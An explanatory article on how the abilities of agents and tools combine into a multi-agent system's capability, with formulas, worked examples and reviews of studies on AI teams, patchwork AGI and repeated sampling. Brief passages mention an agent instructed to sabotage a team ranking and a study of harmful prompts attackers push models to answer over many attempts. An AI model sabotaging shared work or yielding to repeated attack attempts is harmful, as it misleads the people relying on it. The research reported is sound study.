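# How the abilities of components combine into the capability of an AI agent system

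## Four ways of combining abilities

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works towards a goal in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, reads the result, and then chooses the next action. An agent system is one or more agents working on a single task, together with their tools and the rules for sharing work. What the system can do from start to finish may differ from what any one part can do.

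Four simple models relate the abilities of components to the capability of the whole system. In the strongest-member model, a system is as capable as its best single agent. In the coverage model, it can do whatever at least one member can do. In the weakest-link model, it is limited by the weakest component that the task needs. In the chain model, a task succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

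Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write an agent system as $S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$. $A$ is the set of agents (possibly just one), $E$ is the environment they act in, $C$ is the pattern of communication between them, and $\Omega$ is the orchestration policy, the rules that divide and direct the work. A component is any one agent, model or tool inside a larger system. AIhub's *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* (2024) uses the word similarly, counting repeated calls to models, document retrievers and external tools among the interacting components of a "compound" system.

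Test scores for the agents measure $A$ but not $C$ or $\Omega$, so each of the four models makes assumptions about those two. One important model is routing, which sends each subtask to the member best at it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) builds on routing in its patchwork AGI hypothesis, the idea that general intelligence may first appear in a group of narrower agents.

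The choice of model matters for safety rules, because developers tie those rules to capability thresholds, which are levels at which a developer or regulator requires new safeguards. Under the arrangement described in the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, if a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, its developer must judge whether the model with added safeguards is safe enough to deploy or train further. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Most company policies compare their thresholds with the results of model evaluations, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,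 a review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. But users can combine a model with other components after those tests, so developers may have to infer what the whole system can do from test scores for its parts.

### The formulas

Suppose a system has $n$ members. Under the strongest-member model, if member $i$ scores $v_i$ on the whole task, the system's score is

$$V = \max(v_1, \dots, v_n).$$

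A country's high-jump record works this way: it is the height that its best jumper has cleared.

The coverage model starts from sets. If $K_i$ is the set of things member $i$ can do, the system can do everything in the union

$$K = K_1 \cup K_2 \cup \dots \cup K_n.$$

A hotel desk can help a guest in any language that at least one clerk on duty speaks.

The weakest-link model looks at the parts of the task. If the task needs $m$ parts and the system performs part $j$ at quality $q_j$, then

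$$V = \min(q_1, \dots, q_m).$$

A convoy that has to stay together sails at the speed of its slowest ship.

In the chain model $q_j$ is a probability, the per-step success: the chance that step $j$ goes right, given that the earlier steps did. The chance of finishing is

$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_m.$$

A traveller with three connections to make, each with a 90% chance of success, makes all three about 73% of the time.

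The formulas return different kinds of result. Coverage gives a list of abilities, the chain model gives a probability, and the other two give a score on whatever scale the tests used. The maximum and the union are taken over members, so adding a member can never make the result worse, while the minimum and the product are taken over the task's requirements, so adding a requirement can never make it better. Some apparent disagreements between the models come from this difference alone. The product of a set of probabilities is never higher than their minimum, and it is lower when several steps are imperfect.

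### Steiner's tasks and Hirshleifer's goods

Most of these distinctions are much older than language models. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how individual contributions combine. In an additive task, such as pulling a rope, contributions add up. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a mathematics problem, the group settles on one member's answer, so the best member sets the result. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain together, everyone has to finish, so the weakest member sets the result. Steiner separately distinguished tasks that a group can divide among its members from tasks that it cannot. Coverage belongs with the divisible tasks because it requires a way to assign different pieces to different people.

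The economist Jack Hirshleifer arrived at a similar division in 1983 while studying public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. The amount available may be the sum of individual contributions, the largest contribution ("best-shot") or the smallest ("weakest-link"). A later note, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), describes cases between the sum and the minimum by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Weights of one throughout produce the sum, and a weight of one on the smallest contribution and zero on the others produces the weakest link.

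Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' total effort or on the height of its lowest point. If there are several walls, only the highest may matter. Varian adds that many systems mix these cases. Both economists studied how much effort people choose to make when others share the benefit. Their formulas carry over to agent systems more safely than their conclusions about free riding, because an agent's test score is not a choice about effort. Neither list includes the product, whose best-known economic use is in Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production.

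### Three agents and one task

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with a financial report. One agent coordinates the work and writes the summary, while others search for company filings, extract the figures and run the analysis. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the four models differ. The task has four steps, and each entry is an agent's chance of doing a step correctly if the earlier steps were done correctly.

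| Agent | Search | Parsing | Calculation | Writing | Whole task, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.9% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 8.1% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7.2% |

The last column is the product of the other four. B is the best agent and finishes about 8% of the time, so the strongest-member model gives the system a completion rate of about 8%. Removing C doesn't change that figure.

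If each step goes to its best agent, with A searching and writing, B parsing, and C calculating, every step has a 0.9 chance of success. The chain model then gives the system a $0.9^4$, or about 66%, chance of success. Without C, B does the calculation with a 0.3 chance of success, and the system's chance drops to about 22%. The weakest-link model gives 0.9 with C and 0.3 without.

Coverage depends on the success rate at which a component counts as able to do a step. With a cut-off of 0.8, A can search and write, B can parse and C can calculate, so the three together cover the task, but A and B alone do not. With a cut-off of 0.3, B covers all four steps alone, although it fails at the whole task more than nine times in ten. With a cut-off of 0.95, no component counts as able to do any of the steps.

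| Model | A, B and C | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest member | 8% | 8% |
| Coverage, cut-off 0.8 | all 4 steps | 3 of 4 steps |
| Weakest link, with routing | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chain, with routing | 66% | 22% |

Removing C lowers the routed system's completion rate more than removing A or B, even though C has the lowest average score across the four steps (0.55, compared with 0.575 for both A and B). The system would still finish 24% of the time without A and 29% without B.

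The minimum and the product both fall by a factor of three when C leaves, because only one step changes. A longer task can lower the product without lowering the minimum. If C stays and the task gains a fifth step that some agent does correctly 90% of the time, the product falls to 59% while the minimum stays at 90%.

The 66% rests on assumptions that real systems may not meet. The router must know which agent is best at each step. If it picked an agent at random for each step, the system would finish about 10% of the time, and if it always picked the worst agent, about 1%. The agents must also pass their work along without loss, and B must parse the documents A finds as well as it parsed those in its test.

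These agents could achieve more than 66% if all three attempted every step, their errors were independent, and a perfect checker picked out a correct answer whenever there was one. The chance of getting a given step right would then be $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is agent $i$'s chance. Over the four steps this gives 86%, which is an at-least-one-correct bound. *A Test Score Based Approach to Stochastic Submodular Optimization* (Sekar, Vojnovic and Yun, 2016) lists this "success probability" function among the standard ways to value a group.

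If the checker sees only finished reports, the same formula gives 19%. "Strongest" can therefore mean either the agent with the best average record, which finishes 8% of the time, or the best of three independent attempts, which succeeds 19% of the time. The strongest-member model uses the first meaning. *Team Performance with Test Scores* (Kleinberg and Raghu, 2015) describes a team that keeps its best attempt as having a contest structure.

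### From minimum to maximum

The minimum and the maximum are the two ends of one family of averages. The power mean of $n$ positive numbers with exponent $\rho$ is

$$M_\rho(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\rho} \right)^{1/\rho}.$$

A low exponent gives more influence to the small numbers and a high exponent to the large ones. The routed system without C has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and its power mean rises with the exponent:

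| Exponent $\rho$ | Name | Value |
|---|---|---|
| towards $-\infty$ | minimum | 0.30 |
| $-1$ | harmonic mean | 0.60 |
| towards 0 | geometric mean | 0.68 |
| 1 | arithmetic mean | 0.75 |
| towards $+\infty$ | maximum | 0.90 |

With C restored, all four scores are 0.9, and so is every mean. The exponent affects the mean only when the scores differ, and its effect grows as they become more uneven.

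The chain model is slightly outside the family. Its product is the geometric mean raised to the power of the number of steps ($0.68^4$ is about 0.22), so the two rank systems identically on tasks of equal length. If a task doubles in length at the same per-step success, the product falls while the geometric mean stays the same.

The choice of exponent in a power mean can change the result greatly. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied the power mean to published scores for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, on ten broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and vision. The arithmetic mean was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean roughly zero. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, which would have made the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, and the 16% depends on how tiny that number is. The scores describe one model's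 abilities rather than the parts of a system, but the same arithmetic applies to both, and a weak-link view and an averaging view of the same profile can differ by a factor of three or more.

Economists know nearly the same function as the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use it to connect Hirshleifer's cases:

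$$G = \left( \sum_{j} \beta_j x_j^{\rho} \right)^{1/\rho},$$

where the $\beta_j$ are positive weights. With weights of $1/n$ it is the power mean. With weights of one, the version in Sekar and colleagues, an exponent of one gives a plain sum, which suits outputs that add up but not success rates, since those cannot exceed one.

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, measures how easily one input can replace another. At $\rho = 1$ it is infinite, and a point gained in search exactly makes up for a point lost in calculation, at any level. At $\rho = 0$ it equals one, and the function becomes a weighted geometric mean, which economists call Cobb–Douglas. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity falls to zero, and in the limit better search cannot make up for bad calculation.

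Above $\rho = 1$, the elasticity is negative, which means that uneven inputs produce a higher output than even inputs with the same total. At $\rho = 2$, for example, scores of 1 and 0 have a power mean of 0.71, while two scores of 0.5 have a power mean of 0.5. As $\rho$ keeps growing, the function approaches the maximum and the elasticity rises towards zero. An elasticity close to zero can therefore mean a weakest link if it is positive or a best shot if it is negative, so $\rho$ is the less confusing label.

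### Why coverage is not in the family

A power mean uses one number from each member, regardless of which skills that number counts. Suppose two agents each have two of the four skills in the example, so each scores 2. If both can search and write, the pair has two skills, but if one can search and write while the other can parse and calculate, the pair has four. The power mean is 2 in both cases, whatever the exponent. It could not be 4, because a power mean never exceeds its largest input.

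Kleinberg and Raghu proved that no method of scoring candidates individually can guarantee a nearly optimal team when the aim is to cover as many perspectives as possible. Their construction divides a long list of perspectives into blocks of $k+1$, where $k$ is the team size. Each candidate has $k$ of the perspectives in one block, so all candidates look equally well informed. A team drawn from $k$ different blocks has $k^2$ perspectives, while a team drawn from one block has only $k+1$. For a team of ten, that is 100 perspectives against 11. For any scoring rule, there is a pool of candidates in which the top scorers all come from the same block, even though a far better team is available.

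The result does not extend to contests, where an individual test can work if it measures the right thing. Average performance is a poor guide. Ten agents that always score 1 have a best score of 1, while ten that score 100 once in a hundred tries and otherwise zero have the same average but an expected best score of about 9.6. Kleinberg and Raghu instead score each candidate by its expected best result over $k$ tries. Picking the top scorers on that test yields a team within a constant factor of the best possible one, however large the team. The constant in their proof is about 30, so the guarantee rules out very bad teams more than it predicts performance precisely.

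Keeping more than one number per agent solves the problem with coverage. The union can be calculated from the scores of A, B and C on each step, but not from their averages.

### Putting one model inside another

The models can also be nested. Let $p_{ij}$ be agent $i$'s chance of success at step $j$. The routed system takes the best agent within each step and then multiplies across steps, while the strongest-member model multiplies across steps for each agent and then takes the best agent:

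$$\prod_j \max_i p_{ij} \approx 0.66, \qquad \max_i \prod_j p_{ij} \approx 0.08.$$

Both calculations use the same scores and the same two operations, but in a different order. Routing can never score lower in this calculation, and the difference between the two results is what perfect routing adds. If one agent were best at every step, the difference would be zero. A minimum can replace the product. The routed system's lowest step score is 0.9, while C, the single agent with the highest minimum, has a lowest score of 0.4.

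Coverage has the same form if each score is replaced with 1 when it reaches the cut-off and 0 when it does not. Multiplying the best agent's score at each step across all steps then gives 1 exactly when the members together cover the task. Coverage and the routed chain model therefore assign the same agents to the same steps. But coverage treats the remaining 10% chance of failure at each step as zero, while the chain model compounds it across steps.

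Nesting also changes how much a new member adds. With a union, or with the expected best of several attempts, returns diminish, so a new member adds no more to a team than it would to a subset of that team. In the routed chain, a new member can add more to the larger team. C adds 24 percentage points when it joins A alone and 44 when it joins A and B, because a correct calculation helps more often once B has made the parsing before it reliable.

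## The view that a team is as good as its strongest member

Under the strongest-member model, a new agent adds nothing to a team unless it is better than every agent already there. The case for this view is clearest when answers are easy to check. If one agent solves an equation, the others can confirm the solution by substituting it back in, so they have no reason to keep their own answers. Weaker agents then do no harm, because the team can see that their answers are wrong, but they also don't help if the best agent can already solve every problem they can.

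If a team were only as good as its strongest member, developers could test each model separately and use the highest score as the team's score. Adding weaker models to a tested one could never push the team over a capability threshold.

The argument needs agents that recognise right answers, but it also needs a best agent that can solve everything its teammates can. Suppose agent A solves problems 1 to 7 on a ten-problem test and agent B solves problems 6 to 9. A is the better agent, with seven, but a team that recognised every right answer would solve nine. This higher figure is the team's at-least-one-correct bound. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if agent $i$ gets problem $k$ right and 0 otherwise. On a test of $K$ problems, the two figures are

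$$\text{best member} = \max_i \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} c_{ik}, \qquad \text{at least one correct} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max_i c_{ik}.$$

A team would do exactly as well as its strongest member if it knew which agent was best overall and always copied that agent's answers. A team that can recognise right answers should do better, unless its strongest member already solves every problem that any other member solves.

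### Best members in human groups

Psychologists call an answer demonstrable if a member who has it can show the others that it is right. The answers to Patrick Laughlin's letters-to-numbers problems are close to fully demonstrable. A hidden code assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J. On each turn, solvers propose a sum such as A + B, learn the result in letters, guess at the code and learn whether they guessed correctly. In a 2006 experiment, groups of three, four and five people did better than the best of an equal number of people working alone, according to ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*. Laughlin attributed this to the groups' ability to adopt correct responses and reject wrong ones. The Psychologist reported that groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Clément, Krause and colleagues (2013) also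 found, in *Collective Cognition in Humans*, that groups outperformed their best members at reconstructing a sentence.

Groups do less well when a right answer is harder to prove. In the Moon Survival exercise, a group ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and NASA's ranking serves as the answer key. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies by Bonner and by Yetton and Bottger, which found that human groups reach their expert's level once they know who the expert is. Without that knowledge, groups usually beat only their average member.

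Bottger and Yetton, in *Improving Group Performance by Training in Individual Problem Solving*, gave 80 groups the Moon Survival problem. Training that raised members' resources by 0.6 standard deviations raised group performance by the same amount. This result fits the strongest-member model and a model based on the average member equally well.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 online group chats about the Wason task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Groups averaged about three people. After discussion, 64% of groups scored higher than their members' average starting score, but only 18% scored higher than their best member's starting score. About 48% scored below their best member's starting score, and the remaining third matched it. Beating the best member's starting score was demanding because the group's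 final score was the average of its members' final scores, so one unconvinced member could lower it.

Tak and colleagues also tested groups of three small open models with a similar protocol. Depending on the models, the groups did better than the member with the best initial answer in 7% to 50% of runs and worse in 22% to 41%. Groups that mixed models lost that member's advantage more often than groups of identical models, mainly because they began with more conflicting answers. When only one of the three agents started with the right answer, the group finished with a worse result than that agent's initial answer about half the time.

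### Four agents, four rounds

Pappu and colleagues tested whether AI teams use their experts as well as human groups do. Each team had four agents with no assigned roles. The agents first answered alone, then shared their answers and discussed the problem for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each agent then gave a final answer, and a majority vote decided the team's answer.

Three of the tasks came from psychology. In two of them, Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, teams rank 15 items by their importance for survival. Lost at Sea is set after a yacht fire. A team's error is the total distance between its ranking and the experts' ranking, from 0 for a perfect match to 112 for a fully reversed order. In the third task, Student Body President, agents rank four candidates. The information that all agents share points to the wrong candidate, and only the hidden facts reveal the best one. The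 maximum error on this task is 8.

The teams used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Some teams used only one of the models and others mixed them. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it all the specialist information. In the "expert revealed" condition, they also told the team who the expert was and instructed the other agents to start from the expert's ranking.

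| Average error (lower is better) | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert revealed | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

These teams did much worse than their best member. Pappu and colleagues divide the shortfall into an identification gap, which disappears once the team learns who the expert is, and a leveraging gap, which remains. On the two survival tasks, nearly all of the shortfall was a leveraging gap, but on Student Body President, naming the expert removed almost half of the shortfall.

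The loss came from mixing an expert with non-experts, not from communication alone. When all four agents had the specialist information, the team did about as well as a single expert, and slightly better on two tasks.

Transcripts suggest that compromise is one reason teams fall short of their expert. In two of the three tasks, teams did worse when non-experts proposed compromises between their own rankings and the expert's, and better when they deferred. The correlation between compromise and the size of the shortfall was 0.55 on Moon Survival and 0.69 on Student Body President, but only 0.18, and not statistically significant, on Lost at Sea. Stronger instructions helped somewhat. An automated prompt search produced a prompt that told agents to copy the expert exactly, which cut the Moon Survival error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone in that test.

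Larger teams fell further behind their expert. Across teams of two, four and eight agents, the correlation between team size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 and was statistically significant on every task, whether or not the team knew who the expert was. The voting rule may account for part of this, since the expert has half the votes in a team of two and one-eighth in a team of eight. Giving each member a smaller share of the vote also seems to protect teams from bad members, since an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

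In another version of these tasks, the researchers split the specialist information among the four agents. For Lost at Sea, they compared these teams with a single agent that had all the information. No team member had all of it, so the gap between the teams and the single agent does not measure how far a team fell short of its best member.

### Reading the benchmark results

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams 100 problems from each of five benchmarks: MMLU Pro (academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). Each team combined four different models, which on some benchmarks included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On these benchmarks, a higher score is better.

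| Accuracy (%) | Vote without discussion | Team, not told | Best single model | Team, told who was best on each problem | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

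The paper reports that teams underperformed by 6.3% to 41.1%, but these figures compare uninformed teams with the at-least-one-correct bound, not with the best single model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team's 28% is 41.1% below the bound of 47.5% but only one percentage point below GPT-5's 29%. Uninformed teams trailed the best single model by 0.5 to 2 percentage points on four benchmarks and by 10.5 points on MATH-500.

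Discussion brought most teams close to their best member's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a majority vote without discussion scored only 14%, because GPT-5 was about twice as accurate as its three teammates and they could outvote it. Discussion doubled that score. On MATH-500, where two of the four members scored below 40%, discussion raised the majority-vote score by only two points.

Teams that were told which agent was best on each problem beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 8 points. No real team would have this information, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert for each problem. On SimpleQA, the prompt also told agents that the expert's initial answer was known to be correct. A team that always copied the named agent would have solved every problem that at least one agent got right, yet on Humanity's Last Exam the informed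 team scored 11.5 points below that bound. The paper's conclusion that teams use known expertise poorly therefore holds, but informed teams fell short of the bound by about 4% to 24%, which is less than the headline range.

The bound is also a harsh standard because it counts lucky guesses, which discussion could not reliably identify. Four independent random guesses on a question with four options include the right answer 68% of the time.

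With 100 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and a score near 86% has a margin of about 7. Gaps of 0.5 to 2 points could therefore reflect no difference, or even a modest advantage for the team. The 10.5-point gap on MATH-500 is more likely to be real. Its margin would be about 13 points if the team and the model had answered different problems, but they answered the same ones, which should narrow it. All five gaps favour the best single model, which is weak evidence that the team does slightly worse, since all five would point the same way about one time in 16 if neither side were better. The evidence that teams beat their average member is much stronger, because they did so by 9 to 13 points on every benchmark.

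### Mixing models or resampling the best one

In a Mixture-of-Agents system, several "proposer" models answer a question without discussing it, and an "aggregator" model writes a final answer based on theirs. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that a mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, while GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%. GPT-4 Omni was not part of the mixture, so this result doesn't show how the team compared with its own best member.

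*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a mixed team of models with its strongest member. The best single model scored 53.1%, and a mixture of six models scored 59.1%. But when six samples from the best model replaced the six proposers, a method called Self-MoA, the score rose to 65.7%. This result is consistent with a version of the strongest-member view in which the best member gets as many attempts as the whole team.

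Li and colleagues then combined a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model in 13 different proportions. Every mixture that included the coding model scored lower on a code-reasoning test than the coding model did alone, and the same happened with the mathematics model on mathematics. The general model, which wrote the final answers, was much weaker than the specialists at their own subjects. On a test that combined all three subjects, the two best mixtures scored 60.0% and 59.9%, slightly higher than the 59.7% for repeated samples from the best all-round model.

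They also tested which summary of the proposers' accuracy best predicted the final score after accounting for diversity. One was the power mean, which gives stronger models more weight as its exponent rises. Raising the exponent from 1 to 4 increased the share of variation explained from 77% to 85% on general knowledge and from 69% to 78% on code. On mathematics, where the aggregator (the model that writes the final answer) was weak, the share fell from 76% to 67%. A team's result therefore moves closer to its best member's when the aggregator can judge the proposals.

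*When Agents Disagree* (2026) explains the conflict between the two Mixture-of-Agents papers in a similar way. It argues that diversity helps only if the system selects or combines answers well enough, and that both papers kept this ability fixed. The choice of members also matters, since agents that make the same errors gain less from being combined. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that choosing members for complementary errors as well as quality produced better teams than choosing on quality alone.

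Simple voting rarely makes use of such differences. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 open models in teams of up to 30 agents. On problems with a single right answer, mixed teams beat their average member but not their strongest. On rough numerical estimates, where a team can average its members' guesses, a team of five small models beat all of its members. Averaging doesn't require the team to identify the best guess, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

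### When two agents do worse than one

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 models small mazes to solve alone and in pairs. Each agent in a pair saw a map with about half the cells hidden. The two maps together showed the whole maze, and both agents had to agree on every move. An agent working alone received both maps. Nearly every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than alone.

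The strongest-member model can't explain this loss, since the two members are equally capable. But the solo agent had more information than either member of a pair, so the experiment measures how much performance is lost when agents have to exchange information, rather than the effect of simply adding a teammate. Some failures were basic, as when one agent gave positions as row and column and its partner read them as column and row.

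When Davidson and colleagues paired strong models with weak ones on a maze task, the pairs generally did no better than the stronger model did with a copy of itself. Scores also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser way of describing the maze. Some pairs did worse than either model did with its own copy.

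Newer models still have trouble with imperfect partners. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 240 tasks with other language models as partners. Each model's score counted only tasks that it could solve alone. Every model passed most of the baseline tasks, but scores fell by 20 to 47 points when a teammate created a problem. The study did not repeat the four-agent discussions, so it does not show whether teams of newer models would now match their best member in that setting.

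In another kind of task, no single agent has enough information to find the answer. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks on which 15 models persistently failed to pool their information. Larger models and those with stronger reasoning were not reliably more successful.

### Neither a ceiling nor a floor

Teams can also do much better than their best member if they first learn how to work together, as Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues found in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026). Their mathematics team was o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Using 15 competition problems for training, o3-mini studied the team's earlier discussions and proposed better ways to organise them, for example by setting who should speak in each phase and who should check disputed steps. The researchers kept up to ten of these strategies and used them unchanged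 on new problems, where o3-mini chose the final answer.

Across five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the team averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for its best member and 59.0% for the at-least-one-correct bound. A single agent that played all the roles, with about the same total computing budget, averaged 58.7%. In one problem, all three agents began with wrong answers. o3-mini had the key idea but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the result. Individual members might still have been able to solve the team's extra problems alone, because the bound gave each agent only one attempt, while the team held up to ten discussions.

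A second team, which worked on knowledge and logic, gained less. It averaged 72.8%, above its best member (65.9%) and a single agent playing all the roles (72.1%) but below its bound of 79.6%. In 87.9% of cases at least one of its discussions produced a right answer, but the team often failed to choose it. To measure how easy right answers were to recognise, Pappu and colleagues showed ten outside models one correct and one incorrect solution from the team and asked them to pick the better one. Across eight benchmarks, teams tended to improve more over their best member where the outside models succeeded more often, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

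Teams that discuss a task without structure therefore often perform about as well as their strongest member, but a team can do better or worse than that. Testing each model separately gives a reasonable first estimate for agents that talk freely and then vote, although a team with several weak members may fall well short of it. These tests don't give a safe upper limit for a team that organises its work well, even if coordination tends to help less when the single agent is already good. The risk of underestimating a team is greatest on tasks where agents can recognise a right answer, which are the same tasks where separate testing seemed sufficient.

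## The view that a team can do whatever any member can do

Under the coverage model, an agent that is worse than its teammates at almost everything still adds to the team's capability if it can do one thing that they can't. The range of tasks the team covers matters more than how good each member is, so a group of narrow agents could in principle be more capable than a single general one.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

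Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Under the patchwork AGI hypothesis, general capability first appears in a group of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and "affordances", such as access to particular tools. Most safety methods assume that AGI will first appear as one powerful system.

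The agents do this by routing each task to the best-suited agent. If no agent is skilled enough, the group can break the task into smaller pieces, reframe it or work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to specialise for two reasons. Developers usually write an agent's scaffolding, the code and prompts around its model, for one domain, which can make the agent worse at other work. Frontier models also cost more than most tasks are worth, so businesses have a reason to buy cheaper, narrower agents.

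In their financial-report example, Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group can do financial analysis, although none of its members can. The union of the members' skills includes searching, parsing, calculating and writing, but not producing the finished report. The hypothesis must therefore also assume that a group can complete any task if its members can do each part. Someone has to know how to divide the task and combine the results.

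Agents that cannot communicate cannot pool their skills. Tomašev and colleagues therefore regard shared protocols as a critical condition for patchwork AGI. Their examples are the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange work. Such standards let agents discover one another's skills, and the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the skills.

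The change could be gradual, as the network accumulates skills, or sudden, if someone introduces a better orchestrator to agents that already have the necessary skills between them. The agents may not need a central orchestrator if they can borrow or buy skills from each other. People could fill some gaps, for instance by doing physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

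Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a 2019 model in which advanced capabilities come from many limited services, is a forerunner of this idea. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of one service that models the world, another that plans and a third that makes decisions. One service's output can be another's input, and some services build new ones. The collection can be very competent even though each service has limited resources and pursues only a short-term goal.

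### Adding up skills

The size of a union depends on how much its members overlap. For two agents with skill sets $K_A$ and $K_B$,

$$|K_A \cup K_B| = |K_A| + |K_B| - |K_A \cap K_B|.$$

Suppose agent A translates from French, German, Spanish and Italian, agent B from Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and agent C from German, Portuguese and Polish. The agents' individual language counts add up to ten, but the team covers only six languages. A brings four of them, B adds Portuguese and C adds Polish. C would add three languages to an empty team, two to a team of A alone, and one to a team of A and B. Returns diminish because a larger team may already have some of the new agent's skills.

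Real models show the same pattern. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often at least one model in a pool answered a question correctly. Expanding a very small pool to a moderate size produced the biggest gains, and further models added little. Pools of the models with the highest average accuracy also did consistently better than random pools of the same size, though this is a much weaker result than finding the best pool. These findings are consistent with Kleinberg and Raghu's proof that individual scores can't guarantee good coverage, because the proof describes a worst case. In ordinary pools, a model that answers more questions correctly also tends to answer more of the questions the others miss.

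### Many attempts by one model

A single model that tries a problem several times resembles a team of identical members. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty. Its skills are the same in each case, but whether it "can" solve the problem depends on how many attempts it gets.

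In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how "coverage", the share of problems that a model solves in at least one attempt, grows with the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source software, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. The small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems, but needed 10,000 attempts per problem.

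The title refers to the monkeys that eventually type out Shakespeare. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. A claim about coverage therefore means little unless it specifies the number of attempts. Even 10,000 attempts each were too few for the Pythia family of models to solve any of the programming problems.

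### Why average coverage grows slowly

The formula predicts that a model's chance of failing at a given problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Yet across a whole benchmark, Brown and colleagues often found a much slower improvement, close to a power law. If $c$ is average coverage, then

$$-\log c \approx a k^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. When coverage is high, $-\log c$ is nearly equal to the average failure rate, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides that rate by about the same factor.

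Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They tested 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts that attackers try to make models answer, and confirmed that failure on individual problems fell exponentially. The power law comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty.

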